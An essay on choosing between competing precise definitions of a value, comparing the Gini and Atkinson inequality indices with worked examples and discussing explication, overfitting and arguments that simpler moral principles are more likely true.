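# Choosing among competing definitions of a value: simplicity, elegance, tractability and what they leave undecided

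## How one value can have several precise definitions

A terminal value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as equality, welfare or the satisfaction of people's preferences. Few people who hold such a value could define it. A specification of a value, sometimes called a formalisation, is a definition precise enough to rank outcomes without further judgement. For the best-studied values, economists and philosophers have produced several specifications that all look reasonable but recommend different acts. One way to choose among them is to use non-moral criteria and take the simplest specification, the most elegant, or one whose verdicts somebody can compute. How far such criteria can settle the choice is a question for ethics and for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

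People often care about something without having a definition of it. A commenter on *Choose your (preference) utilitarianism carefully*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a person who decides to do something nice for a friend, meaning something that benefits her and does more than give the giver a warm feeling. The commenter points out that this person already groups and ranks states of the world without any "thou shalt". The person doesn't need a theory of what makes the friend's life go well, either. Similarly, someone can mind that one family lives on a tenth of its neighbours' income without ever having heard of an inequality index. Such a person has judgements about cases, some firm and some faint. The fit of a specification is the degree to which it agrees with those judgements.

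Our judgements about particular cases are enough for everyday purposes, but not for hard cases, where two outcomes differ in several ways at once and no judgement comes. They also don't settle trade-offs. A finance minister who can raise average income by 5 per cent, but only with a little more inequality, needs to know how much inequality to accept for that gain, and believing that inequality is bad doesn't tell her. Nor can someone who leaves decisions to a statistics office, a trustee or a computer program pass on her own sense of the cases with the instructions. *utilitarian inequality metrics*, another LessWrong post, adds a public reason for agreeing on a few measures, which is that they make it harder to cherry-pick statistics. It also notes the usual drawback, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to go bad once people aim at it.

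### Two measures of inequality

Suppose three people share an income of 12, either as 2, 2 and 8 or as 1, 5 and 6. To get from the first distribution to the second, we take one unit from the poorest person and two from the richest, and give all three to the person in the middle. Which distribution is more unequal?

The most popular index goes back to the Italian statistician Corrado Gini. As *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank textbook of 2013, describes it, the index measures the average difference between pairs of incomes, relative to the mean. With n people, incomes x₁ to xₙ and mean income μ, the formula is

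G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. In (2, 2, 8) the three pairs differ by 0, 6 and 6, which makes 12, or 24 once each pair counts in both orders. Dividing by 2 × 9 × 4 = 72 gives 0.333. In (1, 5, 6) the differences are 4, 5 and 1, which makes 20 over ordered pairs, and 20/72 is 0.278. On the Gini index, (2, 2, 8) is the more unequal.

The British economist Tony Atkinson proposed a different approach in 1970. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, sets out the derivation. It starts from an imaginary judge who assigns every distribution a level of social welfare. One then looks for the income that, if everyone received it, the judge would rate exactly as high as the actual distribution. This is the "equally distributed equivalent" income, and the index is the fraction by which it falls short of the mean.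 Atkinson's judge adds up a function of each person's income, and a single parameter, ε, fixes how strongly the judge dislikes inequality:

A = 1 − (1/μ) · [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)), for ε ≠ 1

A = 1 − (x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ)^(1/n) / μ, for ε = 1

When ε is 1, the equivalent income is the geometric mean. For (2, 2, 8), the product of the incomes is 32 and its cube root is 3.175, so the index is 1 − 3.175/4 = 0.206. For (1, 5, 6), the product is 30, its cube root is 3.107 and the index is 0.223, so (1, 5, 6) is now the more unequal.

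Both calculations are correct. The indices disagree because they weigh the three transferred units differently. Creedy explains that the Gini reflects a welfare function that weights incomes by inverse rank, so that among three people the lowest income has weight 3, the middle one 2 and the highest 1. Under those weights, the move to (1, 5, 6) subtracts 3 at the bottom and 2 at the top and adds 6 in the middle, a net improvement. Atkinson's index with ε = 1 depends on proportional changes. The poorest income halves, the middle one grows by a factor of 2.5 and the top one shrinks to three quarters. The product, 0.5 × 2.5 × 0.75, is about 0.94, which is below 1 and so a net loss.

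Atkinson gave his parameter a concrete meaning with a leaky bucket. The judge carries a dollar from a richer person to someone with half the income, and part of it spills on the way. With ε = 1 the judge still approves of the transfer so long as 50 cents arrive. With ε = 0.2, 87 cents must arrive. A change in ε is enough to reverse the verdict on the two distributions:

| Index | (2, 2, 8) | (1, 5, 6) | More unequal |
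|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.333 | 0.278 | (2, 2, 8) |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.102 | (2, 2, 8) |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.206 | 0.223 | (1, 5, 6) |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.333 | 0.451 | (1, 5, 6) |

The reversal happens at an ε of about 0.75. Such clashes are not limited to sets of three conveniently chosen numbers. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* compares the incomes (4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 16) and (3.4, 6.1, 6, 6.5, 14, 16), in thousands of dollars. The Gini falls from 0.282 for the first list to 0.280 for the second, while the Atkinson index with ε = 1 rises from 0.127 to 0.132.

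Economists have a test for when the choice of index makes no difference. The Lorenz curve of a distribution plots, for each percentage p, the share of total income that the poorest p per cent receive. If one curve lies above another at some points and below it at none, all indices in a large class give the same ranking. An index belongs to this class if it stays the same when people swap incomes, when the whole population is copied, and when all incomes are multiplied by the same number, and if it never rises when a richer person transfers income to a poorer one without changing their order. Some theorists derive an index from axioms like these. The test does not rank (2, 2, 8) and (1, 5, 6), because their curves cross. The poorest third receives a sixth of the income in the first and a twelfth in the second, but the poorest two thirds receive a third in the first and half in the second.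 Creedy remarks that crossing curves are more common in practice.

Comparing the pair directly may narrow the choice without settling it. Someone may judge that halving the poorest person's income plainly outweighs anything the person in the middle could gain. That judgement rules out the Gini and every Atkinson index with ε below about 0.75, but it leaves all those with a higher ε, and they disagree about other cases. For example, if a small transfer goes to someone with half the giver's income and only 40 cents of each dollar arrive, it raises welfare if ε is 2 and lowers it if ε is 1. Judging more cases would narrow the range further, but people's judgements get weaker as the differences get smaller, and few people have a view on whether ε should be 1.1 or 1.2.

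This back and forth is supposed to end in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when she has adjusted her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they agree and none of them gives her reason for further change. Along the way, she may give up a principle that clashes with a firm judgement, or a judgement that clashes with a principle she has good reason to keep.

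Preference satisfaction, like inequality, can be defined in several ways. *Choose your (preference) utilitarianism carefully* lists at least six choices facing a utilitarian who wants people's preferences satisfied. Should misinformed preferences count as they stand, or as they would be if the person knew the facts? The same question arises for irrational preferences and for those malformed in some other way. Does a preference matter only while someone holds it, or also before and afterwards? Is a preference a feeling or a pattern of behaviour? Is it satisfied only by an event in the world, or is the experience of satisfaction enough? Two answers to each question would give 64 combinations, though some of the questions overlap and the post also allows intermediate answers.

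### Explication and the charge of changing the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purposes. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) discusses Carnap's standard example. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and it serves fishmongers well. Biologists replaced it for their own purposes with a concept Carnap called *piscis*, which means roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate.

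Carnap judged such a replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree. Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most of the contexts where they used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences, such as no longer counting whales as fish. Exactness requires explicit rules of use and less vagueness than before. A concept is fruitful if it lets people formulate many general statements, such as empirical laws or theorems, and Brun argues that normative statements can count too. Simplicity applies to the form of both the definition and the laws that connect the concept with others. Carnap gave simplicity the least weight and used it only when two candidates did about equally well on the other criteria.

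The Gini and Atkinson's index are both exact, and both match the everyday idea of inequality over a wide range of cases. Simplicity does not clearly favour either. The Gini's definition is arguably simpler because it needs no parameter, but the welfare function behind Atkinson's index is a plain sum over persons that takes no account of rank. Brun concedes that there are no exact rules for balancing the criteria against each other and that one should not in general expect a single winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, goes further and says there can no more be a "correct" replacement for a concept than a "correct" choice of language. Carnap did not see this as a defect, because he wanted concepts for particular theoretical purposes. An economist can report the Gini in one chapter and Atkinson's index in the next, but someone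 who cares about equality and must choose between the distributions (2, 2, 8) and (1, 5, 6) has to pick one index.

P. F. Strawson thought this procedure missed the point. In a passage quoted in Pinder (2018), *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, he compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wished he understood the human heart. Strawson wrote in 1963 that to offer exact scientific concepts to a person puzzled by an everyday one is "to change the subject". Pinder reconstructs the reasoning with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke, who wonder whether it is really warm. If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because temperature has a narrower role than warmth, but they have not learned why the puzzle arose. The same worry applies to values, where it is more practical. A woman troubled by inequality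 who adopts the Gini index must count the move to (1, 5, 6) as progress. If that appals her, the index measures something other than what she cared about.

Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who slices tissue with a microtome is not evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Pinder cites, found this reply weak because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's is about ordinary language. Maher's own defence is better. Trying to state a question exactly often exposes an ambiguity in it. If the exact and inexact concepts agree in known cases, that is some reason to expect them to agree in a new one. And one can translate a proof about the exact concept back into everyday terms and see whether it still convinces.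 Brun adds that the charge of evasion depends on the purpose. Botanists count aubergines as berries and exclude strawberries, which is useless to a cook but no objection to botany. Anyone who offers a substitute concept should therefore state which departures from ordinary usage are acceptable for the task.

Pinder points out that Maher's kind of argument requires using both concepts side by side, so it doesn't justify discarding the old one. This seems the right way to treat explication for a terminal value. The person keeps her untidy sense of inequality, relies on the index where she has no view, and overrules it where it goes badly wrong. Carnap, by contrast, had full replacement in mind. Keeping both concepts is also harder when she delegates, because the delegate receives only the index.

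### Simplicity, elegance and tractability

Carnap's simplicity was a matter of form. Work on theory choice also discusses a second kind, economy in what a theory takes to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* notes that more of one typically means less of the other. Astronomers posited an extra planet, Neptune, which was not then directly observable, so they could explain the perturbed orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics.

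Specifications of a value face a similar tension between having few principles and having simple concepts. The instruction to satisfy the preferences that people would have if they were fully informed and fully rational is a single principle, but a definition of "fully rational" would be much longer than the instruction itself. A list of ten everyday duties, such as keeping promises and not stealing, has more principles but simpler concepts.

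The Encyclopedia uses "elegance" to mean having few and concise principles. People who call a moral or mathematical theory elegant usually also mean that many verdicts follow from those principles without special exceptions, and that they find this beautiful. *utilitarian inequality metrics* credits Atkinson's family of indices with "a mathematical elegance". The description is apt, since one welfare function yields a measure of inequality, how much leakage the judge will tolerate in transfers from rich to poor, and a rate of exchange between equality and average income. By Creedy's calculation of that rate, average income must rise by roughly 7 per cent to offset a rise in the index from 0.25 to 0.30. The post makes a separate argument from fit. It objects that the Gini becomes insensitive to how poor the poorest are as their incomes approach zero, and it advises readers to test any index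 on invented countries before using it.

A definition is tractable if someone can compute its verdicts, exactly or approximately, with feasible resources. Both inequality indices are easy to compute from a list of incomes. The instruction about fully informed preferences takes one line to write, but nobody knows how to carry it out. Ease of explanation is a separate property. Creedy suggests that the Gini may be popular because a diagram can show it, as twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal of perfect equality.

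Melo (2024) argues in *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice* that an objective measure of simplicity is hard to find, and that philosophers have no way to decide whether economy in entities or economy in concepts should come first. One formal measure is description length, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a chosen language.

### Three uses of a non-moral criterion

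Two people can prefer the simpler of two specifications for quite different reasons. One may want her values to be simple for its own sake, as she wants equality. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that there may be no non-circular answer to why simplicity should count in judging hypotheses, just as there may be none to why one should be rational. A preference for simple values could be basic in the same way. It would then need no further defence, but it would give no reason to anyone who lacks it. She will also have to accept some mismatch between the specification and her judgements about cases, and how much is up to her.

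When two specifications fit our judgements equally well, simplicity can serve as a tie-breaker without overriding any of those judgements. The case for using it this way can be as modest as that a simpler rule is easier to use and check. The biologist Kent Holsinger objected that in science, hypotheses that explain the same facts equally well are comparatively rare, so a tie-breaker is seldom needed. Ties may well be more common between definitions of a value. For someone with no view on whether ε should be 1.1 or 1.2, the two resulting indices fit equally well but rank some distributions differently, so a tie-breaking rule will determine how she acts.

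The most ambitious use of simplicity is as evidence of which specification is correct. The Encyclopedia distinguishes a methodological principle, that it is rational to adopt the simpler theory as a working theory, from an epistemic one, that it is rational to believe the simpler theory, other things being equal. An epistemic principle about equality assumes that one specification is correct whatever anyone chooses, and that simpler specifications are more likely to be correct. If both assumptions hold, simplicity can outweigh a judgement about a case, because the judgement is then only fallible evidence about the same fact. Someone who denies that any specification is correct independently of what people choose can still use simplicity to break ties, or value it for itself, but cannot cite it as evidence of truth.

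## The argument that simpler moral principles are more likely to be true

Anyone who treats simplicity as evidence needs to explain why a simple specification would be more likely to be correct than a complicated one. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who believed in several basic duties with no single principle behind them, wrote in 1930 that he put loyalty to the facts above "a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity". In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao admits that a concern for simplicity can look like a fetish, but defends it with an argument from probability. The argument requires moral realism in a broad sense, the view that there are moral truths in a demanding sense of "truth", whether or not those truths depend on people's minds.

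Zhao begins with an argument from the philosophy of science, which Elliott Sober developed from an idea of Hans Reichenbach's. Suppose two students hand in exactly the same essay. Either they wrote it together or each happened to write the same thing alone. Identical essays are far more likely if the students worked together, so a teacher who began with no strong view should conclude that they did. This is also the simpler explanation, since it posits one piece of writing instead of two, but the teacher can reach it without any preference for simpler explanations.

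Bayes' rule gives the general form. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence. To get the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence, we multiply the odds beforehand by the ratio of their likelihoods:

P(U | J) / P(L | J) = [P(U) / P(L)] × [P(J | U) / P(J | L)]

In the moral case, J is a set of judgements, for example that it is wrong to injure people, break promises or fail to return a kindness. L is the pluralist hypothesis that morality is a list of separate duties. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015) mentions the Ten Commandments and Ross's list as examples. U is the unitary hypothesis that a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong.

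On the pluralist hypothesis, each kind of act could be wrong or permissible regardless of the others. Three kinds of act therefore allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of verdicts, and n kinds allow 2ⁿ. On the unitary hypothesis, a single feature determines every verdict, so m candidate features allow at most m patterns. If all the patterns a hypothesis allows are equally likely, the actual pattern has a probability of 1/2ⁿ on the pluralist hypothesis and 1/m on the unitary one. Once n is fairly large, 2ⁿ is far greater than any plausible m. Zhao concludes that the unitary hypothesis is more likely to be true, unless the pluralist one was drastically more plausible to begin with.

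### Ten judgements and twenty features

So far the argument has taken the moral facts as given. But we have only fallible judgements about them, and a simple theory usually contradicts a few of those judgements. Zhao describes the resulting trade-off in words, but invented numbers make it easier to see.

Suppose a woman has judgements about ten kinds of act, and any of twenty features might be the one that matters. The pluralist hypothesis then allows 1,024 patterns of judgement and the unitary one 20. If she were infallible and one feature matched all ten judgements, the evidence would favour the unitary hypothesis by about 51 to 1.

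But she thinks each judgement has a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken, independently of the rest. For the pluralist hypothesis this makes no difference. All patterns of facts were equally likely, so all patterns of judgements are too, and hers still has a probability of 1/1,024. On the unitary hypothesis, her judgements have to come from the right feature plus some mistakes. If the best-fitting feature contradicts k of the ten, the ratio of likelihoods is

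(1,024 / 20) × 0.9^(10−k) × 0.1^k

The evidence favours the unitary hypothesis by about 18 to 1 with no misfits and by 2 to 1 with one. With two misfits, it favours the pluralist hypothesis by about 4.5 to 1. The formula leaves out the other nineteen features, so it understates the case for the unitary hypothesis if one of them fits nearly as well.

The drop is steep because a feature could easily match eight out of ten judgements by chance. If all twenty features gave verdicts by coin toss, the chance that at least one matched eight or more of her judgements would be two in three, but the chance that one matched all ten would be only about 2 per cent.

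How much a misfit costs depends on how far she trusts her judgements:

| Misfits | 1% chance of error | 10% chance of error | 30% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 to 1 for one principle | 18 to 1 for one principle | 1.4 to 1 for one principle |
| 1 | 2.1 to 1 for a list | 2 to 1 for one principle | 1.6 to 1 for a list |
| 2 | 212 to 1 for a list | 4.5 to 1 for a list | 3.8 to 1 for a list |

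Someone who is 99 per cent sure of each judgement should prefer a list after a single misfit. The right-hand column shows that a person who distrusts her judgements can keep a principle despite one misfit, but that a perfect fit is only weak evidence for it. With only ten judgements, distrust is not enough to save a principle that conflicts with two of them, but it helps much more when there are many judgements. With a hundred judgements and the same twenty features, one principle is still preferable to a list despite up to 14 misfits if the chance of error is 1 per cent, 25 if it is 10 per cent, and 36 if it is 30 per cent.

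A pluralist can attack the assumptions behind these results. The easiest to relax is that the competing views start with comparable odds. Someone who began at 18 to 1 in favour of a list, and then found a feature that matched all ten judgements, would end up roughly undecided.

The even spread over patterns is more contentious. Suppose she judges all ten acts to be wrong, and the pluralist had given each act an 80 per cent chance of being wrong. Allowing for mistakes, each judgement then had a probability of 0.74, and all ten together had a probability of 4.9 per cent. The unitary hypothesis gives them 1.7 per cent, so the evidence now favours the pluralist's list by nearly 3 to 1. A defender of Zhao's argument can reply that the pluralist got the 80 per cent from the same judgements that are meant to serve as evidence, and so has counted them twice. Zhao asks what we would expect if we knew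 only that there are many kinds of duty. It is hard to say what anyone would expect knowing only that, and the size of the advantage depends on the answer.

The number of features can also be manipulated. Grammatically, "being an injury, a broken promise or an unreturned kindness" is one feature. If such combinations count, each of the 1,024 patterns has its own feature and the advantage disappears. So the argument must be limited from the start to features that are simple in themselves, which brings back the problem of measuring how simple a concept is.

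### How far to trust moral intuitions

According to Zhao, realists who accept this reasoning can still disagree about how simple a moral theory should be, because they differ in their starting odds and in how much they trust their judgements. Moral naturalists, who take moral facts to be part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations in morality as they do in the rest of nature. Non-naturalists, who think the moral domain is separate, have less reason to expect them. Many non-naturalists are particularists, who reject any unified theory of which acts are right.

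Ross held that it is self-evident to a mature and attentive mind that an act is right insofar as it keeps a promise, for example, and he compared this to the self-evidence of a mathematical axiom. For him the chance of error in such a judgement was well below 1 per cent. Given that confidence, he was right to keep his list of duties, since any principle that contradicted even one of them would start out far less likely to be true.

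The contemporary philosopher Michael Huemer shares Ross's view that intuition can give us moral knowledge, but thinks any particular intuition has a substantial chance of being false. It may come from a parochial bias, for example, or from the wording of the question. In 2007 he defended what he called revisionary intuitionism, which allows a theory to overturn many common moral judgements. His argument needs the version of the illustration with a hundred judgements, because low trust in intuitions favours a simple theory only when enough judgements remain for it to explain.

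Someone choosing between definitions of a single value usually has few judgements to draw on. A woman who cares about equality, for example, may have firm views on only a dozen pairs of distributions. If she is nearly certain of those views, simplicity should hardly ever overrule one, but if she is less certain, they don't support any definition very strongly.

### Overfitting

Scientists have a more practical reason for distrusting a perfect fit. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can be made to go exactly through any ten measurements taken at different points, including the mistaken ones. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, describes how new measurements then miss the curve. The theorist adds terms until it goes through those too, and the new curve differs widely from the old one nearly everywhere else. No measurement ever looks suspicious, because the curve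 is adjusted to fit them all. Scientists call this overfitting and guard against it by limiting the number of adjustable quantities, or degrees of freedom, even if the fit is looser.

Williamson thinks philosophers have the same problem when they let one counterexample refute a theory. Each judgement about an imaginary case may well be right, but a large collection almost certainly contains an error. If ten independent judgements each have a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 35 per cent, so a definition that agrees with all ten probably includes a mistake. He recommends giving somewhat more weight to simplicity and somewhat less trust to judgements that would lead us to complicate a theory. He also warns that counting adjustable numbers is a crude test of simplicity. A wave with three adjustable numbers can match almost any data if its peaks are close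 enough together, yet few scientists would prefer it to a cubic curve, which has four.

Powers uses Immanuel Kant as an example in *Moral Overfitting*. Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means makes no distinction between men and women. Yet he accepted that a husband is superior to his wife, and worried about whether this was compatible with the equality of the partners. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reasoned, but shows how a theorist could arrive at such a position. People around Kant saw nothing wrong with unequal marriages. A theorist who adds a special clause to the general principle to accommodate that judgement ends up with a theory that also approves of unequal incomes and an unequal place in public life. Kant apparently couldn't see that the judgement was false, but he could have noticed that it needed its own clause, which was a reason to suspect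 it. Someone who amends the Gini index each time it ranks two distributions in a way she dislikes should likewise suspect her own judgements.

Powers is more cautious than Zhao about simplicity and would use it only to break ties. A forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky, but we have no similar way to check whether a moral theory got a case wrong. Scientists can also set aside some data to test the finished model, whereas ethicists may not have enough good judgements to do this. The calculation with ten judgements avoided this difficulty by assuming an error rate, but nobody knows the real one.

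Powers instead suggests being more selective about which cases a theory should fit. Ethicists have long debated whether one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In a variant by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a tractor is also heading for the five, and the person hit by the diverted trolley will stop it. Powers would fit a theory mainly to cases that follow from a simple recipe, such as "harm one to save many", and would not revise it just because it handles the tractor case badly. Powers recommends this as a place to start and allows that an odd case may turn out to be very important. The advice suits someone choosing an inequality index, who can give more weight to her reaction to an ordinary transfer from rich to poor than to her reaction to a society in which one person owns everything.

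### The charge of fetishism

Some pluralists attribute belief in a single moral principle to an excessive taste for simplicity or a wish to imitate natural science. Brand-Ballard (2007), in *Why One Basic Principle?*, defends one such believer, Brad Hooker, who derives familiar duties such as keeping promises from a version of rule consequentialism, the view that rules should be judged by their consequences. Brand-Ballard argues that a single principle has practical advantages that are easy to overlook because they appear mainly when someone has to decide whether our basic duties support some further duty.

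Suppose a nurse wonders whether she has a duty to report a colleague's harmless mistake. If she is a pluralist, with a list of basic principles, she must work out whether fidelity, honesty and the avoidance of harm together yield such a duty, and the list doesn't tell her how to combine them. If she is a monist, with one basic principle, she at least knows which question to ask. Brand-Ballard compares this advantage with the one that generalists claim over particularists, which is that moral principles help us reach verdicts about particular acts. Pluralists are generalists themselves, so they can't easily dismiss the same kind of advantage when monists claim it for deciding what duties we have.

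This answers the charge of fetishism without showing that monism is true. A principle can be convenient for deriving duties and still yield the wrong ones. Hooker's method is also reflective equilibrium, so he wants his principle to agree with the duties most people already accept, whereas on Zhao's argument simplicity can overturn some of them.

### Doubts about borrowing from science

Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, reports that Huemer and Sober each examined whether the best grounds for simplicity in science also apply in philosophy, and that both concluded they do not. This is awkward for Zhao, who took the argument about common causes from the same book by Sober.

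Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines four grounds for thinking that simpler theories are more likely to be true. One is that scientists have relied on simplicity and been very successful, which suggests that it is a mark of truth, but philosophers have no comparable record of success. The other three are mathematical, and he tests them on two disputes: whether the mind is physical, and whether properties exist in addition to the things that have them. He concludes that none of the four extends naturally to either dispute. He doesn't test them on ethics, where the three mathematical ones seem to apply rather better.

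One argument that simpler theories are more likely to be true starts from the premise that there is a simplest possible theory but no most complicated one. Since the probabilities of all degrees of complexity must add up to 1, they have to approach zero as complexity increases, for example as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Huemer objects that the disputed views about the mind don't form an endless series. This objection doesn't apply to lists of duties, since one can always add another duty. But the probability only has to fall eventually, so it could still be highest for a list of seven duties.

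Another argument for favoring simpler principles is that there are more complicated theories than simple ones. Twenty features yield 20 theories with one feature and 1,140 with three. If the correct theory is as likely to have three features as one, each one-feature theory is 57 times as probable as each three-feature theory. This is a reason to favor a particular simple definition over a particular complicated one, but not to think that the correct definition is simple.

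Huemer favours the likelihood account, which has the same form as Zhao's argument. If your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment, a power cut is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a simultaneous crash, because two separate failures could have happened at many different times. If you come home after six months and find both off, the power cut is still the simpler explanation, but two separate failures are more likely, since each had half a year to happen. On this account, simplicity counts only when the simpler hypothesis makes a prediction that could have turned out false and the evidence confirms it. Huemer argues that the view that the mind is physical makes no such prediction, because its defenders can adjust their claims about which brain states go with which mental states as freely as their opponents can.

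How much support a moral principle gains from fitting our judgements depends on how precisely the theorist has specified it. "An act is wrong if it causes pain" has definite consequences, but "An act is wrong if it makes lives go worse" can fit almost any set of judgements if we adjust what counts as worse, so the fit gives it little support. The inequality indices also differ in this respect. The Gini must rank (2, 2, 8) as more unequal than (1, 5, 6), whereas Atkinson's index does so only if ε is below about 0.75. Suppose, for illustration, that every ε from 0 to 2 is equally likely. The probability that Atkinson's index agrees with the Gini is then 0.375. A perfectly reliable judgement that (2, 2, 8) is more unequal would favour the Gini over the whole Atkinson family by 8 to 3, and the opposite judgement would rule the Gini out.

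Sober's doubt is more general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that appeals to simplicity always rest on background assumptions about the subject, and that what makes such an appeal reasonable in one field may have nothing to do with what makes it reasonable in another. *The Material Theory of Induction* argues similarly that simplicity in curve-fitting solves the specific problem of finding a relation that random errors obscure. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further and denies that the more parsimonious of two theories is in general the more probable, other things being equal. Zhao's argument can survive these objections because it relies on assumptions about ethics in particular: the even spread over patterns and the short list of candidate features. A defender has to argue for those assumptions on their own merits and cannot rely on simplicity's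 success in physics.

The newest objection comes from McIntyre (2026), who argues in *Parsimony and Overfitting* that philosophical intuitions are not very noisy. When they are unreliable, the cause is usually a systematic bias, which a preference for simple theories does nothing to correct. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, its readings lie on a smooth curve in the wrong place. If everyone in a society undervalues foreigners, the principle "our own people first" may likewise be simple and fit their intuitions very well. Kant's clause about husbands stood out only because his other judgements about persons were not prejudiced in the same way.

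This damages the argument from overfitting more than Zhao's, but the illustration assumed independent errors. Suppose that the two judgements which contradict the best feature both come from one prejudice, which has a 10 per cent chance of distorting them together. The two misfits then count against the single principle about as much as one would, and the odds change from 4.5 to 1 in favour of a list to about 2 to 1 in favour of a single principle. To make that correction, she needs independent evidence of the prejudice, perhaps from history or psychology, because the principle's simplicity doesn't provide any.

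### Whether elegance adds anything

The likelihood calculation already includes most of what makes a specification elegant. Having few principles limits the number of possible patterns, getting many verdicts right makes n large, and each special exception adds another adjustable part. Adding a bonus for elegance after working out the odds therefore counts the same merits twice.

Inelegance can still be a useful warning. Williamson imagines someone looking from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand, able to tell only roughly where it points. Some philosophers hold that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Williamson shows that any model of the clock that preserves this principle must treat some points on the dial differently from others, although nothing about the dial justifies this. Besides being ugly, he argues, the asymmetry adds a degree of freedom,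 because the theorist has to specify which way the bias goes. An index of inequality that changed when two people swapped incomes would have the same defect, since someone would have to decide whose income counts for more.

The feeling that a moral theory is beautiful would be further evidence for it only if beautiful theories were true more often than others of equal simplicity and fit. We cannot check this, because we have no independent list of true moral theories. J. J. C. Smart suggested that the habit in metaphysics of taking simplicity as a guide to truth may go back to the belief that God made a beautiful universe. Without some such belief, the feeling of beauty is at best a quick way to notice that a theory is simple.

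### If there is no moral fact

Likelihoods compare hypotheses about what is true, so the likelihood argument gives someone who thinks no moral fact is at stake no reason to favor simpler principles. Zhao argues that such a person's other possible reasons for giving simplicity much weight also fail.

Quasi-realists might hope to keep the argument. They hold that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval, and that to call it true that stealing is wrong is just to say that stealing is wrong. A quasi-realist could drop the word "fact" and say only that she is more confident that injury, promise-breaking and ingratitude are all wrong on the supposition that a single principle holds. Zhao doubts that attitudes can account for this confidence. Disapproval varies in strength, but its strength seems to reflect how bad we think an act is, and we can be quite unsure about something terrible.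 One proposal is to measure confidence by how unambivalent a person's attitudes are. But it is still unclear what confidence on a supposition would be, or why ambivalence should obey Bayes' rule. Zhao doesn't claim that these problems are insoluble.

There may still be facts about the person herself. If her scattered reactions to unequal incomes come from one settled concern, they are evidence of what that concern is, and a simple account of it could have the same advantage as a simple account of anything else. Zhao's broad realism also covers moral truths that depend on minds. But it is unclear whether a person's concerns are likely to be simple. Zhao cites psychological work suggesting that quick moral judgements respond to a wide range of features in ways that are very hard to formalise. But Williamson points out that people apply words like "know" effortlessly, which would be close to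 miraculous if the concept had the elaborate structure that some philosophers ascribe to it. Some specifications also differ only where she has no reaction. If she has never cared whether ε is 1.1 or 1.2, a simpler account cannot reveal a hidden preference between them, because she has none.

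## Reasons to prefer a simple definition when no moral fact decides

Suppose the woman who cares about equality doesn't think her concern reflects a moral fact. Then when she chooses between the Gini and an Atkinson index, she is deciding what to aim at, and the likelihood argument doesn't help her. Zhao considers three other reasons for wanting a simple theory, one practical, one moral and one personal, and rejects them all. But Zhao is arguing against theories that overturn large parts of ordinary morality. Someone defining one of her own values wants much less, so the rejections may not apply to her.

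### Ease of use

Simple and consistent theories are easier to use. No one can follow a theory that requires her both to do a thing and not to do it, and ordinary morality sometimes makes such conflicting demands. Zhao mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had a duty to join the Resistance and an equally strong one to stay at home with his ageing mother. Judgments about risk can be inconsistent too. People tend to call a policy safe when they hear that it succeeds nine times in ten, and the same policy risky when they hear that it fails once in ten. In the philosophy of science, Bas van Fraassen similarly defends simplicity because it makes a theory more useful, though not more likely to be true.

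Zhao replies that ordinary moral judgement is already easy to use, because we reach most verdicts quickly and without effort, while a simple theory can require endless calculation. Hedonic utilitarianism has a single principle, to produce as much happiness as possible, but since John Stuart Mill its defenders have advised people to follow rougher everyday rules instead.

This is a good reply to someone who wants a theory to replace her everyday judgement, but a weaker one to someone who wants a definition for cases where no quick judgement comes. Ranking 200 countries by inequality without an index could mean comparing as many as 19,900 pairs, while a computer with an index can do it in under a second. But the Gini and Atkinson's index take about equally long to compute, so convenience is a reason to use an index, not a reason to choose one of these over the other. Convenience counts against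 a short definition that is hard to apply, such as one based on the preferences people would have if they were fully informed.

Zhao also objects that convenience is the wrong kind of reason. If I believe it is permissible to kill one person to save five, I can't justify this belief even partially by saying that my theory is easy to use. Part of this objection still applies to choosing a goal, although that is different from forming a belief about what is permissible. Ease of use is a reason to follow a rule, and people can follow a rule without caring about what it measures. For example, a doctor who weighs her patients because weight is easy to measure still cares about their health.

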